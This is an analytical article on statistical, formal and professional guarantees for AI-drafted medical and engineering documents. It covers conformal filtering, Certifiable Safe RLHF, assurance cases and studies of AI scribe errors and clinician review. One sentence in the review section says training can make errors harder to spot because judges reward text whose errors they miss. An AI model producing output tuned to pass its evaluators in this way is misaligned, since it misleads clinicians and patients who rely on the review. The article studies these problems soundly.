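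The number of checked texts, $n$, limits how strict the guarantee can be, because the error allowance $\alpha$ cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$. With 99 texts, the lowest possible allowance is 1%, and an allowance of 0.1% requires at least 999 texts. An engineering office with 30 checked hazard analyses could not set the allowance below about 3%.

### What the 90% leaves out

An error allowance of 10% permits an average of 100 faulty reports in every 1,000, and the guarantee does not show which reports are faulty. It also counts an invented tumour the same as a trivial slip.

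The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 drafts that the hospital might have checked. In practice, the hospital would check only one set and keep using the resulting threshold, so its true share of fault-free reports would usually be between about 83% and 95%.

Omissions are a larger problem. The filter cannot add a finding that the draft left out, such as a collapsed lung, and an empty report always passes because it contains no false claims. Suppose the hospital filters 1,000 reports, of which 400 end up empty and 100 contain a false claim. The guarantee holds across all 1,000 reports, but 17% of the 600 non-empty ones contain a false claim.

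Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict settings often left empty or uninformative answers. They propose also reporting the error rate among non-empty answers and whether the filtered text still contains enough to answer the question. The tests gave the models enough reference material to answer, so the method may do worse when retrieval fails. Small programs that check whether a reference supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

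*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) measured how deleting sentences affects the quality of radiology reports, though without a conformal guarantee. When the researchers kept only sentences with the highest confidence rating, an automatic quality score fell from 0.262 to 0.097. They interpret the fall as a sign that the deletions removed correct content.

The guarantee can also fail at a new hospital, whose patients, scanners and typical errors may differ from those in the 99 drafts. Chen and colleagues found that it did not hold under such shifts. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) identifies one cause in tests of a program that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim. The guarantee held for unsupported claims like those used to set the threshold. It weakened when the cited passage was on the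 right topic but did not support the specific claim, because the program gave such claims much higher scores. Setting a new threshold with these harder claims restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations that were sound. If a hospital sets its threshold using crude fabrications, the guarantee could weaken in the same way for subtle ones.

The 90% is an average, so as with the routine and complex notes, the figure for one group, such as reports from intensive care, can be much lower. Several successors to the method address this. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues with guarantees for different subgroups of requests, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) enforces the guarantee separately for each group. This works only for groups that somebody has defined and that have enough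 checked texts. With a 10% allowance, each group needs at least nine checked texts, and with exactly nine the hospital has to use the highest of their thresholds, which may delete a great deal. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) instead predicts from each request how strict the filter needs to be. That can make the filter fairer to unusual requests, but the guarantee still holds only on average, not for each request.

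The last assumption is that the labels on the checked claims are right. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They also counted subjective statements as correct, which may not suit a hospital. Many radiology methods use automatic labels. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with the judgement of radiologists, who used criteria that separate clinically important errors from minor deviations. The automatic judgements were "largely decoupled" from what was clinically acceptable. With labels like these, the 90% guarantee can be mathematically correct but refer to something of little clinical importance. The obvious remedy is to have radiologists label the drafts, which should be manageable for a set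 of 99.

### Selecting whole reports

A hospital can also leave the drafts unchanged and select which ones to trust. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) proposes a method that limits the share of faulty drafts among those selected. The paper uses "alignment" for any desired property of an output, so a generated report counts as aligned if it matches one written by a radiologist.

The hospital starts with X-rays that have both a generated draft and a radiologist's report, and marks each draft as good or faulty. It uses some of them to train a small predictor, which estimates how likely a draft is to be good from signs such as how well repeated drafts agree. It keeps the other $n$ drafts for calibration. Each new draft then gets the value

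$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of faulty calibration drafts that scored at least as high}}{n+1}$$

If 29 of 999 calibration drafts are faulty and score at least as high as the new draft, then $p = 30/1000 = 0.03$. A small $p$ means that the predictor rarely gives faulty drafts a score this high.

The software then sorts the $m$ new drafts from the smallest $p$ to the largest. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and selects the first $k$ drafts. Suppose there are 1,000 new drafts, $\alpha$ is 10%, and the rule gives $k = 300$. The limit is then $0.1 \times 300/1000 = 0.03$. A $p$ of 0.03 means that about 3% of all drafts, or 30 in 1,000, are faulty and score this high. About 30 of the 300 selected drafts, or 10%, are therefore faulty. The other 700 drafts go to a radiologist.

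Conformal factuality allows errors in 10% of all 1,000 texts, or 100 faulty texts, and its 90% guarantee need not hold for the ones a doctor decides to use. Conformal Alignment applies the 10% only to the 300 drafts it selects, allowing about 30 faulty ones, which is more relevant to a doctor using one of those drafts. This is still an average, so a particular batch can be worse. The method may also select almost nothing if the generator is weak. In a test on quiz questions with a 5% allowance, it selected about half of the good answers from Llama 2 13B but hardly any from OPT-13B, an older model. The alternative of accepting answers whenever the model's confidence was high enough was also tested, but it exceeded the permitted error rate because the models were overconfident.

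In the radiology test, the share of faulty reports among those selected stayed within the chosen limit, and 500 reference reports were enough for the method to work well. But Gui and colleagues judged the reports with a program, CheXbert, which extracts 14 yes-or-no labels from the generated report and from the radiologist's. The generated report counts as aligned if at least 12 labels match. A missing finding produces a mismatch, but a report could omit a collapsed lung and still pass if enough other labels matched. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's labels can differ from people's judgments and suggest using human labels instead.

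### Proofs, type checks and solvers

A statistical guarantee always allows for some errors. A proof allows none, but it needs an exact statement to prove. Suppose ordinary hospital software prescribes paracetamol at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to 1,000 milligrams, four times a day. For a patient who weighs $w$ kilograms, the daily total in milligrams is

$$D(w) = 4 \times \min(15w,\ 1000) \le 4 \times 1000 = 4000$$

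The inequality holds for every weight, including weights nobody has tested. A longer proof can contain mistakes, but a program called a proof assistant can check each step against fixed rules of logic. A language model can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust the model.

A type check takes less effort but guarantees less. It assigns a kind to every quantity and rejects operations that mix incompatible kinds, such as adding milligrams to millilitres. A calculation that passes has consistent units but may still contain a wrong number.

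A constraint solver searches for a counterexample, which for the paracetamol rule would be a weight at which the daily total exceeds 4,000 milligrams. It can find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A structural solver's result, by contrast, has a small numerical error and covers only one particular structure.

These tools guarantee the formal statement, which somebody has to derive from the brief. The paracetamol proof does not cover a patient who also takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol, or one who needs a lower limit because of liver disease. Likewise, a proof of the formula for a beam's moment does not make a draft correct if it starts from the wrong load.

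A language model can also translate the brief into a formal statement, but that translation is itself a generated text. If 5% of the translations are wrong, up to 5% of the proved results may be proofs of the wrong statement. A developer can estimate this rate from checked examples, but the guarantee for the whole process is then statistical again.

Some important properties, such as the completeness of a hazard analysis, have no formal statement. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for medical devices that attaches the evidence and assumptions to each generated hazard, so that an expert can assess it. The paper explicitly does not aim to prove that the list of hazards is complete. For example, an analysis of only the hardware and software faults in an infusion pump would miss that a nurse under time pressure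 can enter the wrong dose and harm a patient.

### A certificate from training

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, offer a guarantee about the result of training. Their method rewards a model for helpful answers while limiting harmful ones. A second language model, the cost model, gives each answer a harm score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Let $R$ be the average reward, $C$ the average harm score, and $d$ the highest average that the developer accepts. Training tries to maximise

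$$R - \lambda \max(C - d,\ 0)$$

The penalty is zero while the average harm score is within the limit $d$ and grows in proportion to any excess, at a rate set by $\lambda$. According to the team's theorem, if every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best possible model has an average harm score of at most $d + \varepsilon$ and is at least as helpful as the best model that stays within the limit.

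The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the best model exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Its penalty is then greater than $R_{\max}$, so its total is below zero. According to the proof, a model within the limit has no penalty and a total of at least zero, so it would be better. But its total is at least zero only if its average reward is not negative, which the theorem does not state as a condition. Requiring $\lambda$ to be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ repairs the proof, because the total of the model that exceeds the limit then falls below $-R_{\max}$, the lowest possible total for a model within the limit.

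The theorem covers the average harm score on requests like those in training. It assumes that training finds the best possible model, which developers cannot normally confirm. The team also adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is not part of the theorem, and chooses $\lambda$ by experiment instead of calculating it. The value of $\lambda$ affects the size of the bound. Suppose rewards go up to 10 and the limit $d$ is 0.5. With $\lambda = 30$, a value that the team tried, $\varepsilon$ is 0.33, so the average harm score is guaranteed to be at most 0.83 on a scale that ends at 1. With the repaired condition, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, since no score can exceed 1.

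Individual answers can also have high harm scores when the average is low. If 100 answers in 1,000 have a harm score of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective limits harm only on average. They also describe a check during use, in which the model writes several answers and software picks the one with the highest reward after the penalty. If at least one answer is within the limit and $\lambda$ is large enough, the harm score of the chosen answer is at most $d + \varepsilon$. This bound applies to each chosen answer, but it limits only the harm score, which may not match the actual harm.

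The score comes from a cost model, a Llama 2 model that the team trained on 2,500 labelled examples. Human experts reviewed 898 answers that the cost model had classified as safe and found 56 of them unsafe, or about 6%. The method beat an earlier one, SafeRLHF, on harmlessness in about 59% of human comparisons, with ties counted as half. But answers were labelled unsafe if they contained information that could cause harm or help someone break the law, such as how to launder money. A wrong dose in a discharge letter is a different kind of harm, and the experiments did not test clinical or engineering documents. The certificate would apply to correctness only to the extent that the cost model could recognise incorrect texts.

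### Assurance cases

A single theorem or test cannot show that a therapy chatbot is acceptable for adults with mild anxiety, because the conclusion is too broad. An assurance case divides such a conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a form of assurance case for AI in healthcare, with mental health as its main example.

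The proposed concept of alignment plausibility is based on biological plausibility, the explanation a company gives regulators for why its product should work. For instance, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor can explain how changes in the light the skin absorbs track blood flow. Alignment plausibility would similarly explain why an AI system should behave well. It has three levels, modelled on the ethical codes, training and supervision of human therapists.

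At the first level, value specification, the developer writes down the values the system should follow, drawing on clinical codes and making the values specific enough to guide behaviour. For example, the system should not offer reassurance that helps an anxious person keep avoiding what they fear. At the second level, training, the developer shows, with measurements at each stage, that the model has acquired these values. The third level, oversight, is monitoring for drift and slow harm after release, such as a user's growing dependence over several weeks, which no single message would reveal. Problems found there lead to changes in the specification or the training.

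Williams and colleagues concede that the science of alignment is immature. Biological plausibility draws on decades of physiology and pharmacology, while alignment research lacks measurement methods, benchmarks and interpretability tools of similar depth. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because doing so would push developers to create the missing science. That is a reasonable argument for research but a weaker one for trusting a product today, because without good measurements a developer can give a plausible explanation that nobody can refute.

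Williams and colleagues illustrate the argument with TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product. They argue that the claims about values, training and oversight are each necessary, and together sufficient, to show that people can trust it to benefit its users and not harm them. The case of the missed drug interaction suggests that the claims are not sufficient. A model could have the right values, acquire them fully in training and work under close supervision, yet still recommend the wrong antibiotic because it lacked information about the interaction. Oversight could stop the error from recurring, but would not have prevented it the first time.

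Williams and colleagues could reply that accuracy can be one of the specified values. They also want training to treat psychological literacy as a basic capability, and ask for evidence before and after release that the system follows its values in practice. If that evidence showed that the system was accurate enough for its use, the three claims would come much closer to being sufficient. But much of the argument would then depend on the evidence of accuracy, so it should be a separate claim. Otherwise a reader could take good values and careful training as evidence of accuracy. Human professions similarly require examinations in addition to codes, training and supervision.

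The heart drug flecainide also had a plausible mechanism, but a trial showed that it harmed patients. A plausible mechanism is a good reason to expect a result, but someone still has to measure it.

Alignment plausibility is better evidence of correctness for some texts than for others. A therapist's reply often has no single correct version, so the specified values largely determine what a good reply is. The three claims are poor evidence, however, that a particular medicine list is correct. Williams and colleagues also distinguish systems that cannot cause harm, systems that external controls prevent from causing harm, and systems that people can trust even without such controls. They argue from trust because a filter on single messages cannot catch harm that builds up over many conversations. For a discharge letter, one can often argue from control instead, since a program can block any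 letter whose medicine list does not match the record.

Williams and colleagues tie their claim to a defined use, population and set of controls, but they give no probability, so alignment plausibility is not a guarantee in the sense used here. An assurance case can, however, include guarantees as evidence. Suppose a hospital has established that at most 1% of its discharge letters have a wrong medicine list, at most 10% contain an unsupported claim, and at most 5% omit something important (the numbers are invented). The share of letters with at least one of these faults cannot exceed the sum, 16%, however the faults overlap, so at least 84% have none.

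The calculation covers only the faults on the list. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 14 concern assurance cases, and several use language models to look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A defeater for the hospital's case might be that the software sometimes sends a letter to the wrong doctor. Such a letter can be among the 84% and still leave the patient without the right treatment.

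## Professional review and the errors it has to catch

Hospitals and engineering offices mostly rely on a professional to read, correct and sign the draft, a practice older than statistical guarantees. The signer can fix any kind of error, including kinds nobody has written a check for, and often has information that the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looked. Courts and licensing boards already know how to treat a signature. The arrangement also suits the models' makers, because much of the responsibility for errors passes to their customers.

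Review protects patients and the public only if the reviewer has enough time, can consult the source, and can spot an error in text that reads well. Training can make errors harder to spot, because judges reward text whose errors they miss.

### Errors in tests

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, reports that hallucination rates in such studies range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Readers need to know how a study was designed to interpret its rate.

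Ontario tested AI scribes, which draft visit notes from a recording, before approving them for doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the results. Each vendor submitted its tool's notes on the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals evaluated them. Nine of the 20 approved tools fabricated something, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test that nobody had mentioned, or the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note, and six missed them in both.

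The 45% is the share of tools, not notes, with at least one fabrication, and each tool had two chances to fabricate something. If the risk was independent and equal for every note, about 26% of notes would need to contain a fabrication to produce that result.

Futurism reports that the minister responsible for procurement replied that the errors arose in testing, not in doctors' use of the tools. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) relays the caution that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that the technology changes quickly. Both points are fair, but the tests may also have made the tools look better than they are. Vendors generated the notes offline, so only a signed declaration prevented them from editing the notes, and a vendor could have run a recording several times and sent the best result. Accuracy also counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the evaluation, with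 no minimum, so a tool could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. About 5,000 doctors in the province use AI scribes.

Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared AI scribes with clinicians in a study for the US Veterans Health Administration. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it. NEJM Clinician reports that speakers had accents in two visits and wore masks in one, and one recording was noisy. The human notes scored higher for every visit. For a visit about back pain, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist, and the gaps were even wider with noise or masks.

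The study compared raw drafts with finished human notes, so its results apply only to drafts that reviewers have not yet checked and signed. The human writers also had no patients waiting, so everyday notes are probably worse than theirs.

### Errors in care

In a simulated visit, evaluators can check each note against the recording. In a clinic, often only the doctor and the patient know what they said, so many studies ask the doctor to check the note. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, for instance, relied on clinicians to audit a random selection of their own notes.

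At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and evaluated 356 of the drafts. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. In the table, from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), ratings of 4 and 5 count as serious.

| Error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious case |
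|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark from the visit, wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some drafts had more than one serious error, so 19 drafts, or 5.3%, had at least one. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would be given a draft with a serious error about once a day.

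Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but a smaller share of them were serious (11% against 22%). Both counts are probably too low, because they include only errors that the physicians noticed, typically about four hours after the visit. Nobody recorded an omission if the physician had forgotten the same detail. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and the tool they used is now two years old.

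In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or continue their usual way of working. On a five-point scale, users of both scribes reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". One mild adverse event was reported. The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The trial's main aim was to measure time and burnout. Its evidence on errors comes from users' impressions, so it cannot show whether the signed records became more or less accurate.

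Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises another randomised trial, in which AI scribes saved clinicians about 22 minutes of documentation a day without lowering note quality. This is the best sign here that notes written with a scribe can be as good as notes written without one, although a rare, dangerous error would barely change an average quality score.

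*Ambient AI in primary care* reports that in the British survey of general practitioners, 44% of the 141 users of these tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their generated documents. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Users saw more errors when several patients or carers were in the room and when the patient had a complex history.

Some tools summarise a patient's existing record, and these summaries are harder to review than summaries of a conversation because the reader was not present for most of what they report. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on such a tool at a seven-hospital health system. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 individual facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations.

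That figure is uncertain. The team validated the detector on only five summaries, where physicians disagreed with it on about 9 of 295 facts. If all the disagreements were false alarms and the same rate held elsewhere, about a quarter of the flagged facts would be sound. The team also found, without relying on the detector, that the tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Many notes in a hospital record repeat one another, so the tool may not have missed much, but a doctor could find out only by reading the rest, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. When the tool generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of cases, so a doctor who has checked one version still has to check the next.

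### What reviewers catch

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires finding the errors independently, which few researchers have done. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* provides a small example, an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one hallucination, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who wrote notes with the help of that draft, five removed the false statement and the least experienced left it in. Even if these physicians were typical, the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36% to over 99% for this error, and other errors might be much easier or harder to see.

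Evidence from dictation looks better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the doctors in that study had dictated the notes themselves, and professional transcriptionists corrected the notes before the doctors signed them. A doctor using an AI scribe usually checks the note alone and did not compose its sentences.

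In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in four of the replies. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Clinicians in real pilots did edit AI drafts, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the need for edits as nearly universal. But a doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone without correcting its factual errors.

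The amount of editing is poor evidence of how carefully people check. A doctor may leave a note unedited after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, or may sign it without reading. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 15% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of the light editing may be due to over-reliance, but about two thirds of the evaluated drafts had no reported problem, so many notes may have needed no changes.

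Clinicians' reports of their own trust are also ambiguous. In the preprint on record summaries, 45.9% of the surveyed clinicians were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. Yesil Science takes the low figure as a sign of scepticism, but a patient could equally worry that nearly half would hardly check the summaries.

Reviewers may also relax as the tools improve. In an invented example, a scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes, and its users, who see such errors every day, catch 90% of them. That leaves a serious error in 0.5% of signed notes. A better scribe makes a serious error in only 2% of notes, but its users have learned to trust it and catch just 60%, which leaves a serious error in 0.8% of signed notes. A hospital that compares only the two scribes' drafts could therefore choose the one that leads to more errors in patients' records.

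Careful review takes time. *For the record* reports a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, physicians in the Nabla group spent 3 minutes 49 seconds in total on each note, down from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial. The two times are not directly comparable, because the notes were different and the physicians used Nabla in only about 30% of visits. But they suggest that thorough editing could use up the time saved. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, thinks it already does.

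She also worries that hospitals will expect more work from doctors who have a scribe. Findings from a study of five US hospitals are mildly reassuring. According to Mass General Brigham, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw only half a patient more each week. However, we can't tell from the minutes alone whether they wrote faster or checked less.

### Errors that survive a careful reading

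Reviewers are probably worst at catching omissions. A doctor who reads "metformin" in the note of a patient without diabetes can question it, but a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy still reads smoothly. To notice the omission, the doctor has to compare the note with the recording or their own memory of the visit.

Doctors also leave things out of their own notes. For the six omissions in the emergency department audit, the researchers looked at 36 notes that the six physicians had written without the model. In 21 of them, the physician had omitted the same item. The researchers think this suggests the items were not very important, which is plausible. Doctors may also tend to forget the same things the model leaves out, in which case review would rarely restore them.

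Some false statements are almost as hard to see. Andrews points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike, so a scribe can reverse an instruction by mishearing one word. One of her patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. That error is easy to miss because a patient might well have said she was a vegetarian. A normal examination finding that the model made up is also easy to miss, because most findings are normal.

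Reviewers may catch more errors if they know where to look. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 visits and found that hallucinations and omissions may tend to occur in different parts of a summary. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a hospital would have to repeat it with its own tool.

Software can also link each sentence in a note to the part of the recording that supports it. This makes hallucinations easier to catch, because the doctor can see when a sentence has no source. The links don't help find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. A check for omissions has to start from the recording. For example, a program could list every drug, allergy and symptom that appears in the transcript but not in the note.

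### The engineer who checked one draft and skimmed another

Engineers face the same problem with a missing load or safety feature. The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered such an error in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case describes "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor used to review drafts but has retired. Engineer A uses AI software to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

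Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with professional journals, but only skims the plans and adjusts a few elements to suit the site. The client finds the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, but finds misaligned dimensions in the plans and no sign of some safety features that local regulations require.

The board did not object to using AI for either task. It judged the checking of the report adequate and compared it to an engineer checking an intern's draft. It found skimming the plans unethical because Engineer A had failed to keep "responsible charge" of them. NSPE defines this as active involvement in the engineering from conception to completion, with the engineer or people under the engineer's direction making the decisions. By this definition, reviewing a finished document without taking part in its design is not enough.

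This is a stricter standard than reading carefully before signing. The board expects an engineer to give the software guidelines and constraints, challenge what it recommends, and understand the result. The definition also helps explain why final review suits some texts better than others. A clinic note mostly reports decisions the doctor made during the visit, so the doctor was involved from the start, but a generated treatment plan or structural design contains decisions the signer may be seeing for the first time.

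The ruling is less helpful on how much checking is enough. The board inferred from the errors in the plans that the review was inadequate, but a careful engineer can still miss an error, and one who only skims a design is careless even if the design is correct.

The report was not entirely ethical either, because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information to the software without permission and had not cited technical sources. The board concluded that engineers need not tell a client they used AI unless the contract requires it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, where it found that the software had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the society's code.

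NSPE is a professional society, while state boards license engineers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban. In its 2025 guidelines, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors holds engineers fully responsible for their work, however much AI they used. It also requires them to keep records that demonstrate responsible charge, including the software's input data and output. These records would let an investigator see whether and how an engineer had changed a draft.

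### Responsibility and regulation

Making the signer responsible gives that person a strong reason to check the note, but not the time or the recording needed to do so. The hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees and which scribe to buy, and the vendor decides whether the doctor can trace a sentence to its source. Andrews therefore wants clinicians and vendors to share accountability for accuracy. But doctors may check less if they can blame the vendor. The hospital and vendor could instead be accountable for the conditions of review, while the doctor remains responsible for reading the note.

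According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 telling NHS organisations to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Vendors must also meet the NHS's clinical requirements for accuracy. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally assess their own compliance with its rules, so registration does not mean that a regulator has tested the scribe's notes.

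In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Software that recommends a treatment can qualify only if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The law thus treats being able to review a recommendation as a safeguard, although a doctor who can review it may not do so.

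Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) said in 2025 that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises what people said, but is one if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not mention. A tool can easily blur this distinction. In the Ontario tests, scribes meant only to take notes added referrals and blood tests of their own.

Ontario gave doctors guidelines for reviewing the notes but did not require them to confirm their review in the software. The Auditor General recommended making vendors build in a confirmation step. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a system at Stanford Health Care that already had one, a section of the note that documents the clinician's review. A confirmation reminds the doctor to check the note and establishes who is responsible for it, but a hurried doctor can complete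 it without reading anything. To learn what its reviewers miss, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings.
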